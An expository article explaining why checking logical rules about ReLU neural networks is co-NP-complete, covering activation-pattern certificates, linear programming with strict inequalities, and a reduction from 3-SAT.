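# The computational complexity of checking rules about ReLU neural networks

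## What is a rule about a neural network, and what does checking one mean?

A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple operation, with numerical parameters fitted to data during training. A rule about a network states that if the input meets one condition, the output meets another. For example, a bank might want its loan-scoring network never to give a top score to an applicant with no income. Checking a rule means deciding whether it holds for every possible input, and the computational complexity of this task is how the computing time grows as networks and rules get larger. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proved that the task is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, a standard and much-studied type. This means, roughly, that no algorithm can quickly check every rule for every network unless the famous conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

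### ReLU networks

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Numbers enter at the input layer, each later layer computes its values from those of the layer before it, and the last layer holds the output. The layers in between are the hidden layers. A node in a hidden layer multiplies each incoming value by a constant (a weight), adds up the products together with one more constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network the hidden nodes all apply the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, node $i$ of layer $\ell$ computes

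$$y_{\ell i}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j c^{(\ell-1)}_{ji}\,y_{(\ell-1)j}+b_{\ell i}\Big),$$

where the $c$'s are the weights and $b_{\ell i}$ is the bias. Some authors let the output nodes apply ReLU too, and others leave them as plain weighted sums.

The inputs may be any real numbers, but the weights and biases are rational (fractions of whole numbers). A checking algorithm has to receive the network as a finite string of bits, and not every real number can be written that way. Wurm also assumes that the network computes exactly, with no rounding.

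Here is a very small ReLU network:

$$N(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)=|x_1-x_2|.$$

The network has two inputs, one hidden layer with two nodes, and an output node that adds the two hidden values. On the input $(0.9,\,0.2)$, the first hidden node computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9-0.2)=0.7$, the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2-0.9)=0$, and the output is $0.7$. At most one hidden node is positive on any input, and its value is the distance between the two inputs.

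Few networks are this easy to read. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, compares two networks with the same layout of two inputs and three hidden nodes. The first has only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 on $(3,2)$, 9.026 on $(4,9)$ and 92.79 on $(4,93)$, so it seems to compute something close to the maximum, but even with only three hidden nodes, it is hard to tell from the weights exactly what.

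### Rules and counterexamples

In Wurm's definition a rule is a statement of the form

$$\varphi(x)\Rightarrow\psi(N(x)),$$

in which the condition $\varphi$ concerns only the input and the conclusion $\psi$ only the output. The rule applies to $N$ if the statement is true for every real input $x$, with no exceptions. A counterexample is an input that meets the condition while the network's output breaks the conclusion, so a rule applies exactly when it has no counterexample.

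The network $N(x_1,x_2)=|x_1-x_2|$ satisfies the rule "on the unit square, $N$ is at most 1", where the unit square is the set of inputs with $0\le x_1\le 1$ and $0\le x_2\le 1$, because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. It doesn't satisfy the rule "on the unit square, $N$ is at most ½", because the input $(1,0)$ is in the square and its output is 1. The input $(5,0)$ has output 5, but it isn't a counterexample to either rule because it is outside the square, and a rule only constrains inputs that meet its condition.

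The rule "If $x_2\ge 93$, then the output is at least 93" applies to the network in Bollig's pair that computes the maximum. It does not apply to the lookalike, for which $(4,93)$ is a counterexample.

People extract rules from neural networks to learn what a network does across many inputs at once, because its weights explain little. The work goes back to the late 1980s, and according to *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), the classic methods all approximate a network after training, so some gap between rules and network always remains. Wurm adds that many extraction algorithms rely on randomness and over-approximation. In *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), five networks reached accuracies between 95.1% and 96.3%, while the rules extracted from them reached 92.6% to 94%, so in each of the five pairs, rules and network must have disagreed on at least 1% of cases. *From Abductive Explanations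 to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) measured agreement directly for networks that label the nodes of a graph, and it ranged from 83.5% on one dataset to 100% on another. Even full agreement on a dataset does not show that rules and network agree on inputs outside it.

### Why testing points, or small neighbourhoods, is not enough

A rule usually covers a large region of inputs, and it must hold at every point of that region. The obvious way to test a rule is to run the network on inputs drawn at random from the region. This works well for the false rule "$N$ is at most ½", which fails on two triangles in opposite corners of the unit square. Together the triangles make up a quarter of the square's area, so a small random sample will almost certainly include a counterexample.

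Now raise the bound. The rule "on the unit square, $N$ is at most $c$" fails on a share $(1-c)^2$ of the square. At $c=0.99$ that is one draw in ten thousand. The rule "on the unit square, $N$ is strictly less than 1" fails at exactly two points, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a random draw has probability zero of landing on either. No amount of random testing will expose it, and it is false all the same. (Someone might be content with a rule that holds for nearly all inputs, but deciding that is a different problem, with a complexity of its own.)

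Much of the research on verifying neural networks concerns more local properties, the best known of which is adversarial robustness. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines this as the requirement that the network assign the same class to every input that a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ can produce from one given input. For example, the network must assign the same class to a photograph of a stop sign and all slightly altered versions of it. Checking this goes well beyond testing single points, since a neighbourhood contains infinitely many of them. Formally, robustness is also a rule, whose condition describes a tiny box around a data point and whose conclusion names a class.

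A "yes" from a local check tells you less than a "yes" from a global one, because it covers only inputs near one point. For example, if each coordinate can move by at most 0.1 from $(0.5,\,0.5)$, then $|x_1-x_2|$ never exceeds 0.2, so the bound of ½ holds. The bound fails around $(0.9,\,0.1)$, but the local check at $(0.5,\,0.5)$ doesn't cover that region.

Cutting the region into small boxes and checking them one by one is practical only when the network has few inputs. For the unit square, 25 boxes of side 0.2 suffice. With $n$ inputs, the same grid has $5^n$ boxes, which is about 95 trillion for 20 inputs, and image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

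A computer can check whether a rule holds even though the region contains infinitely many points, at least when linear inequalities describe the rule's condition and conclusion. Bollig shows how to translate such a rule about a ReLU network into linear real arithmetic, a logic of linear inequalities between real numbers, and gives a procedure that determines whether any sentence of that logic is true. The remaining question is how long a procedure has to take.

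### P, NP and co-NP

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about a finite piece of data. In rule checking, the data are the network (its layout, weights and biases) and the rule, both written in bits, and the question is whether the rule holds for the network. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length $n$ of the data, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves. Theorists treat "in P" as the mathematical stand-in for "fast" because polynomials eventually grow much more slowly than exponentials. At $n=100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ has 31 digits.

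The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside P is 3-SAT. An instance is a logical formula such as

$$(a\lor b\lor c)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor c)\land(\lnot a\lor b\lor\lnot c).$$

Each bracket is a clause, which joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the formula joins the clauses with "and". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Setting all three variables to true works here, because every clause then contains something true. Setting $a$ and $c$ to true and $b$ to false does not work, because it makes the third clause false. Three variables have eight possible assignments, and $n$ variables have $2^n$.

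Finding a satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula may take a long search, but checking a given assignment takes a single pass through the formula. A decision problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is the satisfying assignment.

The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates. One example is the complement of 3-SAT, which asks whether a formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that every assignment fails. A single satisfying assignment is a certificate for "no". A "yes" answer is a claim about all $2^n$ assignments, and nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula.

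Rule checking has the same structure. One counterexample refutes a rule, but a true rule must hold for all inputs. A counterexample is a list of real numbers, which might need infinitely many digits, so it takes a proof to show that every false rule has a short certificate refuting it. Other questions of the form "for all inputs in this region" are in the same class. *Hyperlyve* (2026) studies networks whose output certifies that a control system is stable. To do so, the output must be zero at the origin and positive everywhere else in a given region. These conditions are effectively two rules, and *Hyperlyve* proves that deciding whether a network satisfies them is co-NP-complete.

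### Reductions, and what "hard" means

Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone with a fast algorithm for B can then solve A quickly by translating first, so B is at least as hard as A. To prove that rule checking is hard, one therefore has to translate logical formulas into networks and rules. Translating networks and rules into formulas would not prove this.

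A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that every problem in NP reduces to the satisfiability of logical formulas. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls 3-SAT the prototypical NP-complete problem, from which the others derive, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Swapping "yes" and "no" throughout shows that the complement of 3-SAT is co-NP-complete.

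An algorithm that decides unsatisfiability also decides satisfiability if its answer is reversed. A polynomial-time algorithm for any co-NP-complete problem would therefore put 3-SAT, and with it all of NP, in P, making P equal to NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ. Bill Gasarch is persuaded more by the size of that consequence than by the long record of failed attempts to put satisfiability in P, but he grants in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that neither is a proof. The question is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written in November after a run of AI-generated proofs of famous conjectures, Fortnow still counted P versus NP among the problems that AI had not solved.

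"Hard" therefore means that, assuming P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm answers every instance correctly. This describes the worst case, and many instances may still be easy. For example, the two rules about $|x_1-x_2|$ can be checked by hand.

"Hard" also does not mean "takes exponential time". Researchers long worked with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables, for some constant $c>0$. AI models at OpenAI and at Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. The new bounds are less than exponential but still grow faster than any polynomial, so they do not affect NP-completeness or co-NP-completeness. They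 also make no practical difference to solving formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Wurm's theorem

The theorem can now be put exactly. Given a ReLU network and a finite set of rules, deciding whether all the rules apply to the network is co-NP-complete. Wurm proved this for four kinds of rule:

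- Propositional rules, whose conditions and conclusions combine intervals on single coordinates by means of "and", "or" and "not". Both rules about the unit square are of this kind.
- Oblique rules, which also allow linear inequalities that mix coordinates, as in "if $x_1-x_2\ge 2$, then $N$ is at least 2".
- MofN rules, whose condition is a count: at least, at most or exactly so many of the listed conditions hold.
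- Monotonicity rules, which compare two inputs and state that a change in a certain direction never takes away a predicted class or, in another version, never lowers an output. "Raising $x_1$ never lowers $N$" is an example, and a false one for $|x_1-x_2|$: going from $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$ takes the output from 1 down to 0.

The theorem covers standard networks, which return their raw output values, and classifying networks, which report only which output is the largest. It is stated for a set of rules, but this makes little difference because a set applies exactly when each of its rules does. A year later, Wurm (2026) restated the result for the same four kinds in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* and proved by a separate construction that checking monotonicity in even one coordinate is co-NP-complete.

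Checking a rule is in co-NP, so every false rule has a short refutation, however large the network. The problem is also co-NP-complete, so if P differs from NP, any checker that always finishes in polynomial time must give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some networks and rules. This holds even if the checker accepts only rules built from intervals on single coordinates.

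## Why can a false rule always be exposed by a short certificate?

A counterexample refutes a rule, but it may be too long to serve as a certificate. The input $(1/\sqrt2,\,0)$ is a counterexample to "on the unit square, $|x_1-x_2|$ is at most ½", since the output is about 0.707, but the digits of $1/\sqrt2$ never end. This rule also has short counterexamples, such as $(1,0)$, but it isn't obvious that every false rule about every network has a short one.

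Wurm's proof avoids the problem by using a different certificate, a yes-or-no description of what happens inside the network at a counterexample. A computer can quickly reconstruct a counterexample from that description, though perhaps not the same one.

### What the certificate contains

A ReLU node is active if the weighted sum it receives is positive and inactive if it is negative. At exactly zero, either label works, because the node outputs zero in both cases. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which nodes are active and which are inactive. At $(1/\sqrt2,\,0)$, the two hidden nodes of the network for $|x_1-x_2|$ receive about 0.707 and −0.707, so the pattern is (active, inactive).

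The certificate also has one bit for each linear inequality in the rule. Each inequality describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The bit records whether the input lies in the half-space if the inequality is part of the rule's condition, or whether the output does if it is part of the conclusion. The unit square is the overlap of four half-spaces, $x_1\ge 0$, $x_1\le 1$, $x_2\ge 0$ and $x_2\le 1$, and the conclusion $N\le ½$ adds a fifth on the output side. The full certificate for $(1/\sqrt2,\,0)$ therefore doesn't contain the digits of $1/\sqrt2$, only seven bits: active, inactive, four times "inside" and once "outside".

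With one bit per ReLU node and one per inequality, the certificate is never longer than the description of the network and the rule.

### Checking the certificate

The checker first evaluates the logic of the rule, without using the network. One of Wurm's examples has the condition "$x_1$ is strictly between 1 and 2, or $x_2$ is between 2 and 5 and $x_1$ is at least 3". This condition contains five inequalities. The certificate gives a yes or no for each, so a single pass through the formula shows whether the condition is true. The checker rejects the certificate unless the condition comes out true and the conclusion false.

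It remains to find out whether any real input fits the description. Write $s$ for the weighted sum that a node receives and $y$ for its output. The activation pattern lets the checker replace each equation $y=\max(0,s)$ by

$$y=s,\quad s\ge 0\qquad\text{(active)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=0,\quad s\le 0\qquad\text{(inactive)}.$$

Once the pattern is fixed, the network no longer contains the maximum, its only non-linear operation. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, on which the network is a linear function plus a constant. The checker then adds the rule's inequalities, keeping those marked "inside" in the certificate as they are and reversing those marked "outside". The result is a system of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the inputs and the node outputs.

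Linear programming means maximizing or minimizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, or finding that no solution exists. In *A Linear-Programming Approach to Temporal Reasoning*, Jonsson and Bäckström credit Khachiyan (1979) and Karmarkar (1984) with algorithms that do this in polynomial time. The older simplex method takes exponential time in the worst case, but Jonsson and Bäckström doubt that the polynomial algorithms outperform it in practice.

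The proof requires that a rule have a certificate that passes the check exactly when the rule is false. If a rule is false, some real input is a counterexample. Its activation pattern and half-space bits form a certificate that passes, because the counterexample solves the resulting system. Conversely, any solution of the system is an input that meets the rule's condition but whose output violates the conclusion, so no certificate can pass for a true rule. An inconsistent certificate, such as one that puts $x_1$ both below 2 and above 3, fails the check because its system has no solution.

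### Strict inequalities

The opposite of $N\le ½$ is $N>½$, so strict inequalities enter the system even when the rule contains none. Linear programming in its usual form allows only "at most", "at least" and "equal to". The standard remedy is to introduce one extra variable, a slack $t$, and to demand that every strict inequality hold with at least $t$ to spare. The checker solves

$$\text{maximise } t\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_i\le b_i,\qquad q_j+t\le c_j,\qquad t\le 1,$$

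where the $p_i\le b_i$ are the non-strict inequalities and the $q_j<c_j$ were the strict ones. The original system has a solution exactly when the largest $t$ is positive. The cap $t\le 1$ only prevents $t$ from growing without limit.

If $t$ is positive, every strict inequality holds. Conversely, a solution of the original system satisfies each strict inequality by some positive margin. There are finitely many margins, so the smallest is also positive, and $t$ can equal it (or 1, if that is smaller). Dutertre and de Moura, in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, used this observation to build a solver for logical formulas that treats the margin as an infinitesimal symbol instead of computing it. Nalbach, Ábrahám and Kremer (2021), in *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Linear Programming for Strict Inequalities*, gave a general proof that the method is correct. They also point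 out that rescaling an inequality changes which values of $t$ are possible. Writing $2N>1$ instead of $N>½$ can double the largest $t$, so only its sign matters.

Jonsson and Bäckström devised another method for reasoning about the times of events. They split $p<b$ into $p\le b$ and $p\ne b$. To test one condition $p\ne b$, they compute the smallest and largest values of $p$ that the non-strict inequalities allow, and the condition is impossible only if both equal $b$. Testing these conditions one at a time is enough because the solutions of the non-strict inequalities form a convex set, and if finitely many hyperplanes cover a convex set, one of them must contain all of it. So if each condition $p\ne b$ holds for some solution, some solution satisfies them all. Wurm cites a later paper by Jonsson and Bäckström for the last step of the proof, and loosely describes the system in that step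 as "linear equations", although it contains inequalities, some of them strict. Either method can handle the strict inequalities, but the slack method needs only one linear program.

### The four patterns of the running example

For the rule "on the unit square, $N$ is at most ½" and the pattern (active, inactive), the system is

$$\begin{aligned}
&0\le x_1\le 1,\quad 0\le x_2\le 1 &&\text{(the input is in the square)}\\
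&y_1=x_1-x_2,\quad x_1-x_2\ge 0 &&\text{(the first node is active)}\\
&y_2=0,\quad x_2-x_1\le 0 &&\text{(the second node is inactive)}\\
&N=y_1+y_2,\quad N\ge ½+t,\quad t\le 1 &&\text{(the output breaks the conclusion)}
\end{aligned}$$

Substituting gives $t\le x_1-x_2-½$. Within the square, $x_1-x_2$ is largest at $(1,0)$, where it equals 1, so the largest $t$ is ½. This is positive, so the certificate passes, and the linear program produces the counterexample $(1,0)$. The certificate came from $(1/\sqrt2,\,0)$, which has the same pattern, but the check did not need that point.

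For the true rule "on the unit square, $N$ is at most 1", the last line changes to $N\ge 1+t$. Two nodes have four patterns, and for this rule all four fail:

| Pattern | Inputs with this pattern | $N$ | Largest $t$ for "at most ½" | Largest $t$ for "at most 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (active, inactive) | $x_1\ge x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ | ½, at $(1,0)$ | 0, at $(1,0)$ |
| (inactive, active) | $x_1\le x_2$ | $x_2-x_1$ | ½, at $(0,1)$ | 0, at $(0,1)$ |
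| (active, active) | $x_1=x_2$ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
| (inactive, inactive) | $x_1=x_2$ | 0 | −½ | −1 |

The zeros in the last column show why the inequality must be strict. A checker that replaced $N>1$ by $N\ge 1$ would accept $(1,0)$ as a counterexample to a true rule. But the rule "$N$ is strictly less than 1" fails wherever $N\ge 1$. That inequality needs no slack, and the pattern (active, inactive) gives $(1,0)$, one of the two points that random testing has no chance of hitting.

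Confirming the true rule required checking all four patterns. A network with $k$ ReLU nodes can have up to $2^k$ patterns, so checking them all is not, in general, a short proof that a rule is true.

### Why not use the counterexample itself?

The first proof of this kind used the input as its certificate. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied the problem of deciding whether some input in a given set leads to an output in another given set, which later papers call the reachability problem. They argued that it is in NP because one can feed such an input forward through the network and check the output.

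Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. Feeding an input forward takes time polynomial in the length of the network and of the input, but Katz and colleagues gave no bound on the number of digits in the input. If the input had exponentially many digits, the check would take exponential time. Sälzer and Lange did not doubt that the problem is in NP, only that the argument proved it. They add that the gap remained in the extended version that Katz and colleagues published later.

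Counterexamples can get longer as networks grow. Take a chain of $k$ hidden layers with one node each, where every node doubles the value it receives. On a positive input $x$ the output is $2^k x$, and on a negative input it is 0. The rule "the output is never exactly 1" then has a single counterexample, $x=2^{-k}$, which takes $k$ binary digits to write after the point. One extra digit per layer still keeps the counterexample short. In systems of quadratic equations, however, the number of digits can grow exponentially. If the first variable is ½ and each later one is the square of the one before, the $k$-th variable needs $2^{k-1}$ digits. So a proof that short counterexamples always exist has to use the fact that everything here is linear.

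Sälzer and Lange fixed this by using a certificate that records the states of the ReLU nodes instead of the input values. They translated the network and the two sets into what they call a ReLU-linear program, a linear program in which some equations have the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)=y$. The certificate has one bit for each such equation, marking the node as active or inactive. Fixing these bits leaves an ordinary linear program of about the same size, which is solvable in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

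In 2021, Sälzer and Lange knew of no way to show that the original certificate of Katz and colleagues works, but they proved it a year later in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Their proof uses the standard theorem that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Applying this theorem to the linear program for the right activation pattern gives an input of polynomial length, so the certificate works.

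The theorem holds because a linear program attains its optimum at a point where enough of the inequalities hold with equality to determine the point. (If some unknowns remain free, we can set them to zero.) The point therefore solves a square system of $n$ linear equations, and by Cramer's rule each coordinate is a quotient of two determinants. If the coefficients are whole numbers of at most $b$ bits, a determinant is a sum of $n!$ products, each smaller than $2^{nb}$, so it has at most about $n(b+\log_2 n)$ bits. Fractional coefficients make the numbers longer, but only polynomially. The same bound applies to the program with the slack $t$. Every false rule therefore has a counterexample with rational coordinates of polynomial length, even if it also has irrational counterexamples like $(1/\sqrt2,\,0)$.

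The 2022 version also extends the result from ReLU to every piecewise linear activation function, meaning one whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. The certificate then records which piece each node is on. Such a function can jump between pieces, so the conditions on the nodes themselves may include strict inequalities, and the proof needs a small correction to handle them. Sälzer and Lange give every node its own slack, minimise all the slacks together without specifying how, and then check whether all are negative. Minimising their sum could wrongly reject conditions that can be satisfied. For example, the conditions $x<1$ and $-2x<1$, with $x\le 5$, have slacks $x-1$ and $-2x-1$. The sum of the slacks is smallest at $x=5$, where the first condition fails, although $x=0$ satisfies both. Using one shared slack, as Nalbach and colleagues do, avoids this problem. ReLU is unaffected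 because its two pieces meet at zero.

Another apparent route to the same result goes through mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. One writes the sum that a node receives as $y-s'$, with $y$ and $s'$ both at least 0, and uses a variable $z$ that is 0 or 1 to force one of them to vanish:

$$y\le M(1-z),\qquad s'\le Mz.$$

The constant $M$ must be at least as large as any value the node can reach. Sälzer and Lange point out that such a constant is guaranteed to exist only if the input set is bounded in every coordinate. The rule "if $x_1-x_2\ge 2$, then $N$ is at least 2" has an unbounded input set, but the activation-pattern certificate does not require a bounded one.

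Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, used the same kind of certificate for questions about all inputs in a region, a year before the theorem on rules. The certificate consists of the linear piece for each node and the number of one output inequality that fails. Wurm notes that the proof works if closeness to a data point means that no coordinate moves by more than $\varepsilon$, or that the changes add up to at most $\varepsilon$, because linear inequalities then describe the neighbourhood. The proof fails for Euclidean distance because the neighbourhood is a ball and the system is no longer linear.

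### Other kinds of rule, and sets of rules

For MofN rules, Wurm adds only one bit to the certificate for each condition that the rule counts. The checker confirms these bits from the half-space bits, counts how many conditions hold, compares the count with the number in the rule and solves the linear system as before. Writing "at least 10 of these 20 conditions hold" with "and" and "or" can require listing all 184,756 ways to choose ten conditions. The certificate instead marks which conditions hold at the counterexample, and the checker counts them in twenty steps.

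For example, the rule "if exactly one of the two inputs is at least ½, then $N$ is at most ½" is false for $N=|x_1-x_2|$. A certificate marks $x_1\ge ½$ as true, marks $x_2\ge ½$ and $N\le ½$ as false, and gives the pattern (active, inactive). The inputs are not confined to the unit square this time, so the slack $t$ would be unbounded without the cap $t\le 1$. One solution with $t=1$ is $(1,-½)$, where the output is 1.5.

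A counterexample to a monotonicity rule is a pair of inputs, so its certificate contains two activation patterns and the linear system contains two copies of the network. For "raising $x_1$ never lowers $N$", the pair $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ solves the system obtained when both inputs have the pattern (inactive, active). To establish which class wins, the certificate for a classifying network also lists the winning classes and, for every other class, a class with a higher value. All of these comparisons are linear.

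A certificate for a set of rules consists of the index of a broken rule, followed by the certificate for that rule. For a thousand rules, the index takes ten bits.

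## How can a ReLU network encode a logic puzzle?

Rule checking is in co-NP because every false rule has a short refutation, but co-NP also contains many easy problems. To prove that rule checking is hard, Wurm translates each 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network and a rule that holds for the network exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Each variable in a formula is either true or false, and the natural encoding uses an input of 1 for true and 0 for false. But a network's inputs can be any real numbers, so it also accepts 0.7, or ½ in every coordinate. The encoding fails if such an input can count as a solution, and much of the construction is there to prevent this.

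### From a formula to a network

Take a formula with $n$ variables and $q$ clauses. The network has one input $x_i$ for each variable, and its main building block is the clipping function

$$f(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)\big)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } z\le 0\\ z & \text{if } 0\le z\le 1\\ 1 & \text{if } z\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

Below 0, both inner terms are 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is positive, and above 1 the difference is $z-(z-1)=1$. The difference is never negative, so the outer ReLU doesn't change it, but it is included because every hidden node applies ReLU. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) lists this function as the truncated identity or truncated ReLU.

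A literal is a variable or its negation. Wurm gives each variable two literal nodes, one for the variable and one for its negation:

$$v_i=f(2x_i-1),\qquad \bar v_i=f(1-2x_i).$$

As $x_i$ goes from 0 to ½, $\bar v_i$ falls from 1 to 0 while $v_i$ stays at 0. As $x_i$ goes from ½ to 1, $v_i$ rises from 0 to 1 while $\bar v_i$ stays at 0. The two are never both positive. At ½, where the input is undecided, both are 0, so neither literal is true.

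A ReLU network can't simply round each input to 0 or 1, because its output is continuous and rounding jumps at ½. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, note that a continuous function can extract a bit only if there is a gap between the inputs that represent 0 and those that represent 1. Wurm's literal nodes do half of the rounding. They output 0 for every input on the wrong side of ½, while on the other side their output varies linearly with the input.

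For each clause $C_j$, a clause node applies $f$ to the sum of the clause's three literal nodes, and the output node combines the clauses:

$$c_j=f(\text{sum of the three literal nodes in }C_j),\qquad N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(c_1+\dots+c_q-(q-1)\big).$$

No clause node exceeds 1, so the output is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if every clause node does.

The rule is "on the unit cube, the output is at least 0 and below 1", where the unit cube is the set of inputs with $0\le x_i\le 1$ for every $i$. The output is never negative, so only the upper bound can fail. The rule is propositional because each of its inequalities involves a single coordinate.

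### Two formulas worked through

The formula $(x_1\lor x_2\lor x_3)\land(\lnot x_1\lor\lnot x_2\lor x_3)$ has two clauses, so its network computes

$$N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(v_1+v_2+v_3)+f(\bar v_1+\bar v_2+v_3)-1\big).$$

At $(1,0,0)$, the literal nodes $v_1$ and $\bar v_2$ are 1, and the other two literal nodes in the first clause are 0. Each clause sum is 1, so both clause nodes are 1 and the output is $1+1-1=1$. The assignment "true, false, false" satisfies the formula, and the input is a counterexample to the rule. The table lists three other inputs.

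| Input | $v_1,\ v_2,\ v_3$ | $\bar v_1,\ \bar v_2$ | First clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,\,1,\,0)$ | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | $f(2)=1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.9)$ | 0.4, 0, 0.8 | 0, 0 | $f(1.2)=1$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The clause nodes need clipping because a clause can have more than one true literal. For example, the input $(1,1,0)$ makes two literals of the first clause true and none of the second. Without clipping, the output would be $2+0-1=1$, the same as if both clauses were true. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues likewise say the crux of their own "or" gadget is that its output is exactly 1 whenever at least one of its inputs is 1.

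At $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, the first clause has value 0.4 and the second has value 0, so the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.4-1)=0$. At other inputs, the output can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

The simplest unsatisfiable formula says "$x$ and not $x$". To give each clause three literals, repeat each one three times:

$$(x\lor x\lor x)\land(\lnot x\lor\lnot x\lor\lnot x).$$

The clause nodes are $f(3v)$ and $f(3\bar v)$. If $x\le ½$, then $v=0$, so the first clause node is 0. The second is at most 1, so the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+f(3\bar v)-1)=0$. If $x\ge ½$, the roles are exchanged and the output is again 0. The output is therefore 0 for every $x$, and the rule applies.

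The literal nodes are essential in this example. If the network fed $x$ and $1-x$ directly into the clause nodes, at $x=½$ each clause sum would be 1.5, both clause nodes would be 1, and the output would be 1, even though no true-or-false value of $x$ satisfies the formula.

### Why the translation is correct

Suppose first that the formula is satisfiable. Take a satisfying assignment, and set $x_i=1$ for each true variable and $x_i=0$ for each false one. Every true literal's node is 1. Every clause contains a true literal, so its sum is at least 1 and its clause node is exactly 1. The output is $q-(q-1)=1$. This input lies in the unit cube and its output is not below 1, so the rule is false.

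Now suppose that the formula is unsatisfiable, and take any input $x$. Round it to a truth assignment $y$ by setting $y_i=1$ if $x_i>½$ and $y_i=0$ otherwise. No assignment satisfies the formula, so $y$ makes some clause false, and with it all three of the clause's literals. There are two cases for each of these literals:

- If the literal is the variable $x_i$, then $y_i=0$, so $x_i\le ½$ and $v_i=f(2x_i-1)=0$.
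- If the literal is the negation of $x_i$, then $y_i=1$, so $x_i>½$ and $\bar v_i=f(1-2x_i)=0$.

All three literal nodes are therefore 0 at the original input $x$, and so is the clause node. The other $q-1$ clause nodes are each at most 1, so the clause nodes sum to at most $q-1$ and the output is 0. Since $x$ was arbitrary, the network outputs 0 everywhere and the rule applies.

Wurm rounds ½ to 0 as well, but the choice makes no difference because both literal nodes are 0 at ½. By the same argument, any input with a positive output rounds to a satisfying assignment. In the table, $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.9)$ rounds to $(1,0,1)$, which satisfies the formula. The converse is false, since $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ rounds to the satisfying assignment $(1,0,0)$ but its output is 0.

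For the rule about the unit cube, it would have been enough to show that the output never reaches 1 when the formula is unsatisfiable. Wurm needs the full rounding argument only for monotonicity rules. That argument also shows that the output either reaches 1 somewhere or is 0 everywhere, so the rule could instead be "on the unit cube, the output is at most ½", or use any other bound from 0 up to but not including 1. The argument never assumes that $x$ lies in the cube, so the rule could also drop that condition and apply to all real inputs.

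The gap between 0 and 1 also extends the hardness result to classifying networks, though Wurm's proof does not spell out this step. We can add a second output node with the constant value ½. The first class then has the higher output at some corner of the cube if the formula is satisfiable, and the second class has the higher output on every input if it is not. The rule "on the unit cube, the first class never has the higher output" is therefore as hard to check as the original one.

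A year earlier, in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm used a similar network that returned the sum of its clause nodes. That sum reaches $q$ if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds $q-1$ if it isn't. In the newer version, the output node subtracts $q-1$ and applies ReLU, which turns a sum of $q$ into 1 and any sum of $q-1$ or less into 0.

### The size of the network

A reduction must run in polynomial time, so the network's size must be at most polynomial in the length of the formula. A network with one node for each of the $2^n$ assignments would be too large. Wurm's network has four hidden layers, however long the formula is.

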